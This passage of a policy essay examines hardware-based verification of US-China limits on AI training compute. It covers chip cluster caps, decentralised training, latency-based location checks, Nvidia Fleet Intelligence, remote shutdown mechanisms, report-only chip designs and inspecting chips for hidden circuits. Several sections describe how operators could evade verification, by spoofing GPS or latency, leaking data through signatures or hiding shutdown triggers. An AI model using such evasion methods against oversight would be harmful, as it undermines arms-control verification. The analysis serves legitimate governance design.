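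Repairs could restore foreign control. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and each replacement has to join the fixed set. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to update the list of permitted chips securely. If only the manufacturer or a foreign regulator could approve replacements, either could shrink a Chinese cluster over time by refusing approval. The manufacturer could reduce this problem by including spare chips in each set from the start. Automatic shutdown is another danger, because a false alarm would stop the chips as effectively as an order from Washington. China could more easily accept a chip that reported a change in the set and kept working.

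The main alternative is an adjustable cap, which is clearly control from abroad if a foreign authority sets it. Each chip regularly checks how many others it may communicate with, and restricts or shuts down its connections if the authority has lowered the number. This gives the authority the same kind of power over Chinese data centres that the Cyberspace Administration of China complained about in 2025. Limiting bandwidth with ordinary network equipment requires neither a foreign authority nor new chip functions. The host could inspect the equipment, but it would have to admit inspectors or cameras to show that nobody had moved a cable.

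### Training across several small clusters

All these methods rely on chips needing fast links to train one model together, and researchers have been working for years to remove that need. *Agora*, a paper on training over the internet, lists three things that conventional large-scale training depends on: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. Decentralised training is meant to work without them.

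In DiLoCo, a well-known method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites exchange and average the accumulated changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reviews the early results. A model with 150 million weights performed about as well as with ordinary training when the sites communicated only once every 500 steps. In follow-up work, a model with 1.1 billion weights performed slightly worse than with ordinary training using the same compute when the sites communicated every 125 steps, and worse still at every 500. The estimate of 13.1 megabytes a second extends such reductions in communication to a model several hundred times larger and multiplies them by the reductions from compression, which researchers had tested only in fine-tuning. The estimate is therefore a cautious assumption for a verifier, and nobody has demonstrated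 it with a model of that size.

Later work has further reduced the need for fast links. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that sends the changes for one part of the model at a time and lets the chips keep computing while the data travel. In simulations with models of 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, sending the changes in parts kept the chips busy for more of the time than the original method did, though the total amount of data was the same. The simulations ignored the links inside data centres and did not test how good a 100-billion-weight model trained this way would be.

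*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training models of 1, 2 and 7 billion weights from scratch. Each model consists of many smaller networks called experts, and each node trains only some of them. In one set-up, the nodes communicated over 13-gigabit Ethernet, about an eighth of the speed in the American order. Under the order, these nodes would have counted as separate clusters even though they were training one model. The experiments are still small, since Llama 3.1 has almost sixty times as many weights as the largest of these models.

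These results also affect the choice of bandwidth limit. RAND's fixed set would allow each chip one gigabyte per second of outside traffic. That is about 75 times what an entire pod would need under the 13.1-megabyte estimate, so it might not stop a developer who used the newer methods. The one-megabit limit would be much harder to get around. Even the short periods of fast access would be little help to a cheat, because at Llama's pace about 28,000 training steps would pass between them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will lose much of their value as distributed training improves, and recommends them only alongside methods that track or limit total compute.

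Decentralised training weakens a chip count more when there is no bandwidth limit. Three sites with 5,000 chips each would all pass a limit of 12,860, but together they could perform up to 1.17 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Even if communication delays slowed the chips by a quarter, a developer could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time with about 17,150 chips, so adding a fourth site would be enough. Developers have little reason to accept this slowdown while large clusters are legal, but they would if large clusters were banned. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that decentralised training will lose very little efficiency and that verifiers will have to cover small data centres too.

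The formula still holds if *N* includes every chip that could have contributed, wherever it is. But then the verifier needs a count of the country's chips, and a large AI power would have far more than 12,860.

### Size compared with total compute

Reporting a cluster's size reveals less about a data centre's work than reporting its total compute, which can expose the timing of training runs and the operator's efficiency. Size changes only when the operator adds, removes or rewires equipment, and inspectors can check it by counting racks and following cables. For a large civilian site, reporting size would add little to what outsiders can already learn from satellite images and power data.

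Military planners might prefer to report total compute rather than the number of chips, because the total covers only one past quarter, while the number of chips indicates what the site can do for years. A threshold report on compute is also compatible with almost any number of chips, since the host could own a large reserve and leave it idle. Planners would not want either kind of report for a secret site, because it would confirm that the site exists.

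The two could work together if small clusters reported only their size and large ones also had compute meters. To guard against distributed training, the agreement would have to cap the total number of chips at unmetered sites. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and the limit on a training run were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the national cap would be 12,860 chips if runs could last up to 90 days, or 3,170 if they could last up to a year. Those chips could not exceed the training limit by themselves, even if distributed training lost no efficiency. The verifier would still have to make sure that they weren't contributing to a run at a metered site.

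## Leaving out location tracking and remote shutdown

A chip can report its compute or the size of its cluster without stating its location or accepting commands from abroad. An agreement could therefore omit location tracking and remote shutdown, the two functions that the Cyberspace Administration of China named when it summoned Nvidia in 2025. Leaving them out takes some care, because a verifier can infer a chip's location from how a message travels, and an update can add a shutdown function years after the chip is sold.

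### How delay limits a chip's distance

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip whose owner might cheat. The signals don't reliably reach the inside of a data centre, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS prefers to measure delay. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and times how long the signed reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds

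distance ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

A round trip of 10 milliseconds over fibre places the chip within 1,000 kilometres. An operator might use a radio or satellite link that is faster than fibre, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the maximum possible, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres.

A chip that replies slowly may still be nearby, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An operator can also delay replies on purpose, but this can only enlarge the area where the chip might be.

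Using several landmarks can narrow the area. A later document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a scheme in which each landmark times about 20 exchanges and keeps the fastest. The scheme then converts that delay into a distance, using measurements between landmarks whose positions are known. This method has been accurate to about 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks. But the conversion assumes ordinary internet speeds, so an operator with a private fibre line can make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month.

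The method works best for export controls. If an exporter has sold a chip to a customer in Malaysia, a quick reply to a nearby landmark is good evidence that the chip hasn't gone to China. An American verifier would have more trouble confirming that a chip was at a declared site inside China. The landmarks would have to be in China, within reach of the state under inspection, and IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. The verifier would therefore lose less than it might seem by giving up this kind of location report.

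### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that some foreign cloud providers must now install, is the nearest thing to a working example. In December 2025, while the tool was still in development, an Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, TRT World reported.

It is less clear how far the finished product relies on delay to establish location. Nvidia's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* describes the service in some detail but does not mention delay. It explains that the tool groups machines into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location in which the customer enrolled them. If the tool has no other way to establish location, it relies partly on what the customer declares. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that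 Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify locations in audits for the US Commerce Department. According to CBS News, Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that it doesn't consider the software sufficient by itself.

The tool has each GPU cryptographically attest to its firmware once a day or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, without this attestation.

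Fleet Intelligence only reports data, so Nvidia might see a chip in a forbidden region but would have no technical means of switching it off, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The tool is still a bad model for minimal disclosure because it streams power use, temperature, processor use, memory traffic and network health to Nvidia's cloud. Rahman and Tajdari recognised training using only readings of this kind.

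*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the American bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, argues that locating a chip to within about 50 miles is much less invasive than the monitoring Nvidia already sells, which includes power readings that could reveal training schedules. That may persuade an American cloud company that has already accepted the monitoring, but a Chinese official would more likely conclude that China should refuse both the monitoring and the location checks.

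### How a report without a location can still reveal one

Suppose the 20,000 chips in the earlier example answer a verifier's nonce with a threshold report sent over the internet, and the report contains no location. The reply still comes from a network address, which public databases link to an internet provider and often to a city. The verifier can also trace the route messages take and look up the names of the machines along it. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends these methods for checking delay measurements.

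A distant verifier can learn very little from delay alone. A reply that reaches Washington after 230 milliseconds could have come from anywhere on Earth, because the formula allows 23,000 kilometres and no two places are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Servers in Seoul or Hong Kong would locate a site in eastern China more precisely, and any government could afford them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 such servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year. IAPS adds that a sudden change in a chip's usual delay may mean someone has moved it.

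Signing offline removes the delay. The verifier could issue one nonce for all chips in the host state on 1 April and give them a week to sign their reports, which each data centre would save on a local disk. According to Nvidia's documentation (2026), the Fleet Intelligence software already has an offline mode that writes its data to local files. The nonce would have to stay valid for the whole week, much longer than in ordinary cloud services. Intel warns that a nonce can expire while a slow verification service is still working.

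A week also gives the operator time to sign several reports and send the most convenient one, so the firmware should sign only one report per nonce. Signing early doesn't help the operator, because the chip's counter only increases and any work done after signing will appear in the next report.

The reports then need a route out of the country that doesn't reveal where the data centres are. The host state could run a relay that collects reports from every site and sends them in one batch on a fixed date, so the verifier would see only the relay's address. The relay couldn't forge a report because it wouldn't have the chips' keys. It could withhold one, but a verifier that knew how many reports to expect would notice. A batch with one report per site would still reveal the number of sites, but a single report covering all of them would not.

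A relay also lets the host read every message before it leaves, so the reports shouldn't use encryption that the host can't decrypt. Even an unencrypted report could carry hidden data. Many signature methods include a random number, and a chip rigged to leak data could set that number to encode its location or a fragment of a model's weights. Methods that allow only one valid signature for each message prevent this.

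The signing keys must not identify the sites. A register of buyers could link an ordinary chip key to an owner and an expected address. Group signatures with quarterly pseudonyms would prevent this, but the protection might fail if the verifier could run tests on the chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* recognised individual GPUs by physical characteristics of the hardware rather than by their keys, with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The method was meant to catch operators who had extracted a key, but it could also match a pseudonym to a known chip. A report in a fixed format, with one yes-or-no answer and a signature that leaves no room for extra data, couldn't carry the fingerprint to the verifier.

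### What the verifier loses without locations

Calculating total compute does not require knowing where the chips are, and neither does reporting cluster size, which depends on how the chips are linked. But location helps a verifier confirm that the reports come from intact chips and cover every chip.

Inspectors have to find a chip before they can examine it for tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* assumes some inspections will be necessary because no physical protection can be fully trusted without supervision. It also describes a "missing chips problem", in which a government moves chips to a secret data centre and claims they are lost or broken. Regular location reports would make this harder. They could also show many chips accumulating in one area, which IAPS considers a possible sign of a large training run.

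Occasional inspections are only a partial substitute for location tracking. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper about web servers, notes that checking a server's location when issuing its certificate gives no assurance about where the server is later. Similarly, inspectors who count the chips in a hall on Monday don't know whether the chips are still there on Friday.

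The two sides could limit the loss with a sealed list. At the start of each quarter, the host would commit to a record of the chips at each declared site, without revealing it. When inspectors visited a site, the host would reveal the entries for that site, and the inspectors would compare them with the serial numbers in the racks. Even the Chip Security Act could allow such checks, since the CAIS Action Fund mentions on-site audits and inventories as an option for data centres with no outside connection.

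The verifier would lose little by leaving out location tracking at large civilian data centres, because it usually knows their addresses already. It would lose more with chips that the host never declared, but location reports wouldn't help much there either, because a state that hides a data centre will also stop its chips from reporting.

### Four ways to stop a chip from abroad

A host state can judge a shutdown function by asking what would happen if all messages from abroad stopped, as they might in a war or if someone cut the undersea cables.

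| Mechanism | Can a message from abroad stop the chip? | Does silence from abroad stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | Yes, if it reaches the chip | No |
| Expiring licence | Not necessary, since refusing renewal is enough | Yes, once the licence runs out |
| Location lock with foreign landmarks | Yes, if a landmark rejects the chip | Yes, at the next check |
| Foreign update key | Only if someone installs the update | No, unless the firmware expires |

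An explicit shutdown switch is the easiest kind to understand and, in a data centre with no outside connection, the least dangerous. The shutdown order has to come from outside, so the host can block it by controlling the cables and inspecting every incoming file. These precautions fail if the host doesn't know about the switch and the signal can enter by an unmonitored route.

Under an expiring licence, as in RAND's offline licensing, a chip needs the issuer's renewed permission to keep working. O'Gara and colleagues suggest measuring the permitted work in operations or memory transfers. A chip with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second that averages 40% of its peak would use up a licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about 29 days. The issuer could then stop the chip by delaying its answer to an application, which is easier to excuse than sending a hostile order. The host could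 ask for a year's licences in advance, but this would remove most of the issuer's control for that year.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a milder arrangement, in which chips need a licence from only one of several major states. If China were one of them, it could license its own chips indefinitely, even if the United States stopped issuing licences. The requirement would then no longer restrain China, but it could still make stolen or smuggled chips useless to anyone whom none of those states wanted to supply.

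A location lock stops a chip that can't show it is close enough to an approved landmark. Whoever owns the landmarks can shut down every chip in a region but can't single one out. The lock can also stop compliant chips, because slow replies are common. IAPS tested real delay data and thought that the strictest way to convert delay to distance, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, might fail to confirm a chip's true location more than half the time. If China ran the landmarks, no foreigner could trigger the lock, but a foreign verifier would have little reason to trust the lock. According to text quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, the Chip Security Act can't be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

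The holder of an update key can add any of the other three mechanisms later, though the key doesn't stop anything by itself. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chip needs only firmware signature checks, secure storage that keeps its contents without power, and protection against returning to older firmware. These features are fairly common, and a trustworthy compute counter would need them too. A firmware update could therefore turn a chip that only reports into one that needs a foreign licence, with no change to the hardware.

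The host can refuse an update, but if it installs a harmful one by mistake, the protection against older firmware will prevent it from going back. Refusal also fails if firmware expires. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes updates that last perhaps three months, so that every chip follows the current rules. To stop one state from using the expiry to coerce the others, a majority of the signatories could extend the old version. This safeguard doesn't work in a two-state agreement, because a majority of two is both of them, so either state could let the other's firmware lapse by refusing to sign.

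The same paper also gives an argument for mutual shutdown. If each bloc could disable much of the other's AI hardware, a state falling behind could use the threat to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the leader's technology. China might find this attractive while American companies are ahead. But both governments would have to let a rival stop hospitals and banks as well as training runs, and in a crisis each would fear that the other would act first. A state that depended less on AI would also have less to lose by using its shutdown power. Neither government seems likely to accept this when a report would be enough.

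### A chip that only reports

A report-only design would avoid all four mechanisms if it followed these rules:

1. The reporting circuit can read the chip's counters, but it has no connection to the parts that control clock speed, power or links to other chips.
2. It accepts no commands. The only outside data it receives is a nonce of fixed length, which it signs along with the report.
3. Both states sign every update to the reporting firmware, or neither does and the firmware is permanent.
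4. No licence or firmware version expires, and the chip keeps working if a report fails.

A designer could hide a function that stops the chip when it receives one particular number, and the verifier could then send that number as an ordinary nonce. To prevent this, the two sides could create each nonce together. The verifier would commit to a secret random number, the host would publish its own, and the verifier would then reveal the secret number. The chips would sign a hash of the two numbers. The nonce would still be fresh, but neither side could choose its value.

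Joint signatures on updates protect the host from a new shutdown function and the verifier from false reporting code, but they also let either side block repairs. If Chinese engineers found a way to falsify the counters, China could refuse to sign the correction. The United States could likewise refuse to sign a fix for a flaw that its spies were using. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that requiring more states to sign slows changes and gives the most risk-tolerant signatory more say over them. Permanent firmware would avoid these disputes but preserve every mistake. In either case, the reporting circuit should run as little code as possible. If the host blocked a repair, the verifier could announce that it no longer accepted reports from the flawed version, which would at least make the dispute public.

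An operator could exploit the last rule by disconnecting the reporting circuit and blaming a fault. The counters partly address this, because a chip that misses one report still has the full count for the next. For chips that never report again, the agreement could assume that each one ran at full speed all quarter. In the example, this would add 7.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations for each missing chip, instead of the average of 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> that a chip performed. About 8,100 of the 20,000 chips could then fail before the site's total passed 10<sup>26</sup>. A site with ordinary breakdowns would therefore still pass the check, but a data centre that stopped reporting altogether would fail it.

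### When a breach brings only a political response

A critic can object that such a chip does nothing to prevent a violation. The host could report honestly for years, then ignore the limit and train whatever model it wanted while its chips kept working normally. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says the only penalty in an agreement based on verification is that other states retaliate in other ways, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. Quarterly reports make the problem worse because a run as long as the nine-week one in the example could begin and end between two reports, so the verifier would learn of the breach after the model existed.

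Arms-control verification usually works this way, however. Inspectors and satellites can show that a state has built forbidden missiles, but no treaty has let them disable the missiles remotely. Governments decide how to respond. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prohibited. It withdrew from the treaty in 2019, after Russia, by the American account, had already deployed the missile. The case supports both sides of the argument, because verification without enforcement had kept the treaty going for decades, but the response to this breach took five years and didn't remove the missile.

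*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that retaliation could nonetheless keep an agreement stable. It considers two rivals who can either keep the present balance of power or race for dominance and risk a catastrophe that harms both. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance, and the first to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, both will prefer the agreement if they believe the risk of catastrophe is at least about 10%.

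A simplified calculation gives nearly the same figure. Let the present balance be worth 1, winning 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe both 0. If the risk of catastrophe is *c*, breaking the agreement is worth

(1 − *c*) × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 × (1 − *c*)

This is less than 1 when *c* is above 11%, but the result is sensitive to the assumptions. A government that considered winning twice as good as the present balance would break the agreement unless it thought the risk was above 33%.

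The paper also gives a reason the lack of enforcement might help. When one side breaks an agreement that rests only on verification, the other can respond at once because its own chips have never been restricted, so the violator gains a smaller lead. An exception would be a violation so quick and powerful that no response could come in time. The paper argues that this is implausible at present if verification works almost in real time, since the violator might have only hours.

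If a host insists on the least possible disclosure, with reports signed offline every quarter, cheating can go undetected for months instead of hours, which weakens the best argument for leaving out enforcement. Monthly threshold reports would be a reasonable compromise. They would reveal somewhat more about the pace of work, but a nine-week run could no longer fit between two of them.

### Rules that the chips enforce themselves

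Two states that wanted more than a political response could agree on rules in advance and have their own chips enforce them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this arrangement for chips with flexHEGs. These are security systems, proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), that would check and enforce claims about how a chip is used. For example, a chip might block the training of a model above a compute threshold unless the model had passed certain safety tests. Every signatory, or a large majority of them, would have to approve any change to the rules.

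This differs from remote shutdown because nobody abroad decides whether a particular chip may run. The chip applies the same rule in peace and war, and it keeps working without messages from abroad as long as the rules don't expire. A government that abandoned the agreement could start making chips without the rules, but building up a large stock would take time, during which others could react.

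Enforcement on the chip could also reduce disclosure. If a chip can't break the rule, the verifier has less need to know what the chip is doing, and the paper suggests that most AI chips might eventually go largely untracked. China might prefer this to reporting if it cared more about secrecy than about keeping the option to break the rule. Some inspections would still be necessary, because someone could remove the protection.

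The hardest part is writing the rule, because a chip would need a program that could determine from technical data alone whether a computation was dangerous, and the danger often depends on what people do with the result. Even a limit on the compute used for one model requires the chip to identify that model across many runs. A limit on each chip's total operations would be much simpler. If the 20,000 chips in the example evenly split a quarterly limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each could perform 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, or 64% of its maximum, before slowing down. But like any cap on total compute, this would also restrict harmless work.

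To limit the harm from mistakes, the paper proposes that chips always permit some work, regardless of the other rules. This could include any computation on a small cluster with slow outside links, and programs that the authorities have approved as safe. Approval that nobody can withdraw would be especially valuable to a host state, because essential services could continue even if negotiations over the next set of rules collapsed.

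A secret flaw would do more damage in chips that enforce rules than in chips that only report. A state that learned how to free its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign the repair and pull ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. The rivals would have to bypass the restrictions on their own chips before they could catch up. The paper therefore predicts that agreements based on verification would be more stable in most cases, provided that verification would be enough to control the risks. China and the United States could start with chips that only report and leave out enforcement circuits entirely, since even a dormant circuit would revive the suspicion that an update might one day switch it on.

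## Open designs and whether the chip matches them

Even if a chip's makers say it only reports, the host state will want proof that it does nothing else. Many researchers suggest publishing the design, so that anyone can search the circuits and code for a shutdown switch or a secret transmitter. This would remove the fear of hidden functions only if four premises hold:

1. The published design is complete. It covers every part of the chip and all the code that runs on it.
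2. Reviewers understand the design well enough to notice a harmful feature that someone has tried to disguise.
3. The factory made that design and not a slightly different one.
4. Nobody altered the chip on its way to the data centre or after its installation.

Publishing a chip's design helps with completeness and review, but it provides no evidence about whether anyone altered the chip during manufacturing or shipping. Someone has to examine the hardware to check that.

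### An open device beside a closed accelerator

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, contains the most detailed plan for an open governance feature. FlexHEG, the security system mentioned earlier, adds a small second processor with a public design, so Nvidia or Huawei wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets by publishing the design of an accelerator.

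This guarantee processor collects data about the accelerator's work, checks whether the work followed an agreed rule and signs the result. The data stay on site. The processor needs secure boot, a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and enough storage for months of logs. Ideally, it would also be as fast as one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, so that it could repeat a random part of the accelerator's calculations and compare the results.

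Petrie and Aarne would put the guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path, and they call a device in this position an interlock. In the ideal version, all data and instructions pass through it before they reach the accelerator, so it doesn't rely on what the accelerator reports about itself. It also encrypts outgoing data and controls which other devices receive the keys, so it can identify which chips are working together. They roughly estimate that encryption would take work equal to 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3% for its fast links to neighbouring GPUs and 11% for all traffic to its memory. They consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to add an interlock, because a data centre can replace that card without replacing the accelerator.

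The interlocks could count the training compute behind a single model, which a simple meter on each chip can't do:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock then gives itself a new identifier and sets its count to zero.
2. As the accelerator works, its interlock keeps a running count of the operations.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists the count for every accelerator that has contributed so far.
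4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If it already has an entry for an accelerator, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the interlocks passed on only a single total, the first chip would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Even for a million accelerators, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

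A developer could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model elsewhere and reloading it as if it were ordinary data. The interlock could therefore accept a large file from outside only if an auditor has approved it or it is at least several months old. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take at least 30 months.

An interlock has a drawback for a host state that wants a chip that only reports. Because all data must pass through the interlock, it can stop the accelerator by holding data back. Petrie and Aarne mention a simpler version that reads the passing data and leaves the encryption to other hardware. China could accept this version more easily if its experts could confirm that the device can only read.

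### The enclosure around both processors

A secure enclosure protects the two processors and the connection between them. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors whether someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion, for example by measuring a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and then erases its keys or destroys the accelerator with a surge of current. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification. China should insist on a tamper-evident enclosure, because a false alarm or a hidden trigger in a tamper-responsive one could destroy the chip.

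Either kind is hard to build around an AI chip. A single Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. An enclosure also makes repairs harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure around many chips would therefore need spare chips inside, or technicians would have to keep opening it.

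Openness is also unusual in this field. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. The manufacturers publish little about how these products resist tampering, since secrecy is part of the defence. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

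### What flexHEG would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the labour for each part of the project:

- 2 to 10 person-years to adapt tamper-evident enclosures to data centres
- 2 to 4 to assess existing network cards, and 10 to 40 to design an open guarantee processor
- about 24 for software that records what the accelerators compute and checks the record
- at least 14 for automatic checks of whether that work followed the rules

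This adds up to 52 to 92 person-years, or more if the automatic checks become sophisticated. The report estimates that a major effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. A device that only signed threshold reports could omit most of the software for recording and evaluating workloads, leaving roughly 14 to 54 person-years.

Deployment could take two to four years if the device is easy to fit to existing hardware. Building it into the accelerator would take much longer, because manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs and older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The report, published in April 2025, set a target of large-scale deployment by 2027, which even a two-year schedule would barely have met.

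These are estimates for a project that hadn't begun. They assume that data centre operators and chipmakers cooperate, and they leave out the work of persuading two suspicious governments to trust an open device. The labour figures are still useful because they show that designing one costs very little compared with the accelerators.

### What open security chips leave closed

Engineers could start from existing open designs. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a design for a chip that acts as a root of trust. Caliptra, a similar project begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that manufacturers build into larger processors. Petrie and Aarne list both as possible foundations for a guarantee processor.

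Neither project publishes the whole chip's design. OpenTitan publishes the digital logic and firmware, but some analogue circuits and memory cells come from commercial suppliers who keep their designs private. Caliptra's published block depends on a manufacturer's own memory and on fuses outside the block. The processor around it is usually closed, so reviewing all of Caliptra's code would reveal little about the rest of the chip.

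*Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* (Huang, 2026) describes a more recent security chip as "mostly open" and lists the parts that remain closed. These include the framework for the internal data bus, the USB interface circuits, the clock generator, the voltage regulators and the pads that connect the chip to the outside. Huang, an engineer who has long worked on hardware that its owners can inspect, argues that these parts only carry data or supply power, so testers can check that whatever enters on one side comes out unchanged on the other. He admits that this can't completely rule out a backdoor.

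The chip also contains a proprietary processor. Huang could afford to make the chip only because Crossbar, a company designing its own security chip around an ARM processor, let him add an open processor in the unused space. Either processor can run the chip while the other is switched off. A suspicious government would therefore have to verify that the proprietary processor stays off, which is the kind of doubt an open design is supposed to remove. Huang expects fully open chips to need more than a decade to become commercially competitive.

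For a governance feature, the closed parts matter less if they are few and simple. A voltage regulator does not need memory or a radio, so an inspector who found either in it would know something was wrong. An agreement would still need to list the closed parts and a test for each, because the label "open source" does not show how much of the chip the published files cover.

### Whether reviewers would notice

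Publishing a design does attract reviewers. A reader of bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, the version of this account on Huang's blog, read the published files and questioned one of Crossbar's encryption circuits. It seemed to rely on a form of protection that researchers had shown to be insecure by 2005. Huang hadn't reviewed the circuit and thought the reader might be right. Crossbar later explained its design choices in a published response to such comments. An outsider could hardly have raised the question about a closed chip. But the factory had already produced the chips when the reader raised it, and fixing the circuit would require making new ones.

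Finding a deliberate weakness is harder, because whoever inserts it will try to make it look like a reasonable choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Both standards were public, yet experts argued for years about whether they were safe.

The same paper suggests that designers should justify every choice to reviewers from the other states. A strange constant or an unnecessary connection would then stand out because nobody could give a good reason for it. If a state still suspected an existing design, the parties could create a new one together. According to the paper, reviewers are likely to have more success with code and digital logic, whose correctness they can sometimes prove mathematically. Physical defences are harder to check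 because an enclosure that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one.

To avoid relying on a single design, two states could also each supply their own processor built to the same specification, and the device would accept a result only if both processors agreed. A backdoor in one would then do little to help falsify a report. But either state could deliberately make its processor disagree. In the paper's version, a disagreement might lock down the whole device, so each side could stop the other's chips. For a report-only feature, a disagreement should just invalidate the report.

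Some buyers have an incentive to prefer closed designs. Huang says that evaluators who certify security chips give a flaw a lower score if it is easier to find, so publishing the source code can make a chip look worse. Banks and governments often require these certificates, which helps explain why most security chips are closed. China and the United States would need a different standard, because making flaws easy to find is an advantage when both sides are looking for hidden functions before they install the chips.

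### Comparing finished chips with the design

Even a perfect review of the design files doesn't show what the factory made. Laboratories can check, but the process destroys the chip. They remove it from its package, grind and etch it from the back, and photograph the exposed circuits with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the photographs with the published layout.

The best public test of the method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. It examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry names in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process with smaller features. One team made ten small changes for each chip, and another searched for them without knowing what or where they were. Together the chips had about 3.4 million cells, the small standard blocks that make up digital circuits, so the changes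 affected roughly one cell in 85,000.

| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. That chip also produced most of the false alarms. Only 7 of the 367 cells that the software flagged on it had changed, so a person would have had to rule out the other 360. Some false alarms came from dust, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* mentions that a single hair can cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expect better results from a clean room, a microscope built for chips and improved software.

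The experiment was easier than a real inspection in some ways. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they changed the design files and looked for the mismatch. They placed the changes at random, whereas a spy agency would choose the place and form of a change. They also assumed that the original design contained nothing malicious. The study is good evidence that a laboratory can detect many small differences between a design and a chip, but it doesn't show how likely a laboratory is to catch a skilled attacker.

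The team published its photographs, design data and software so that other groups could build on them. Petrie and Aarne later listed physical scans of randomly chosen chips as one way to build trust in a guarantee processor. The 28 nm results may not hold for current AI accelerators, which are made with processes several generations newer.

Chip size is an even greater obstacle. The microscope took 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, checking an 814-square-millimetre H100 would take about three and a half years and produce some 300,000 false alarms. The H100's smaller features would slow the work further. Checking a security chip four millimetres on a side would take about 25 days and produce some 6,000 false alarms. An inspectorate with a few microscopes could check such chips routinely.

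### Looking inside without destroying the chip

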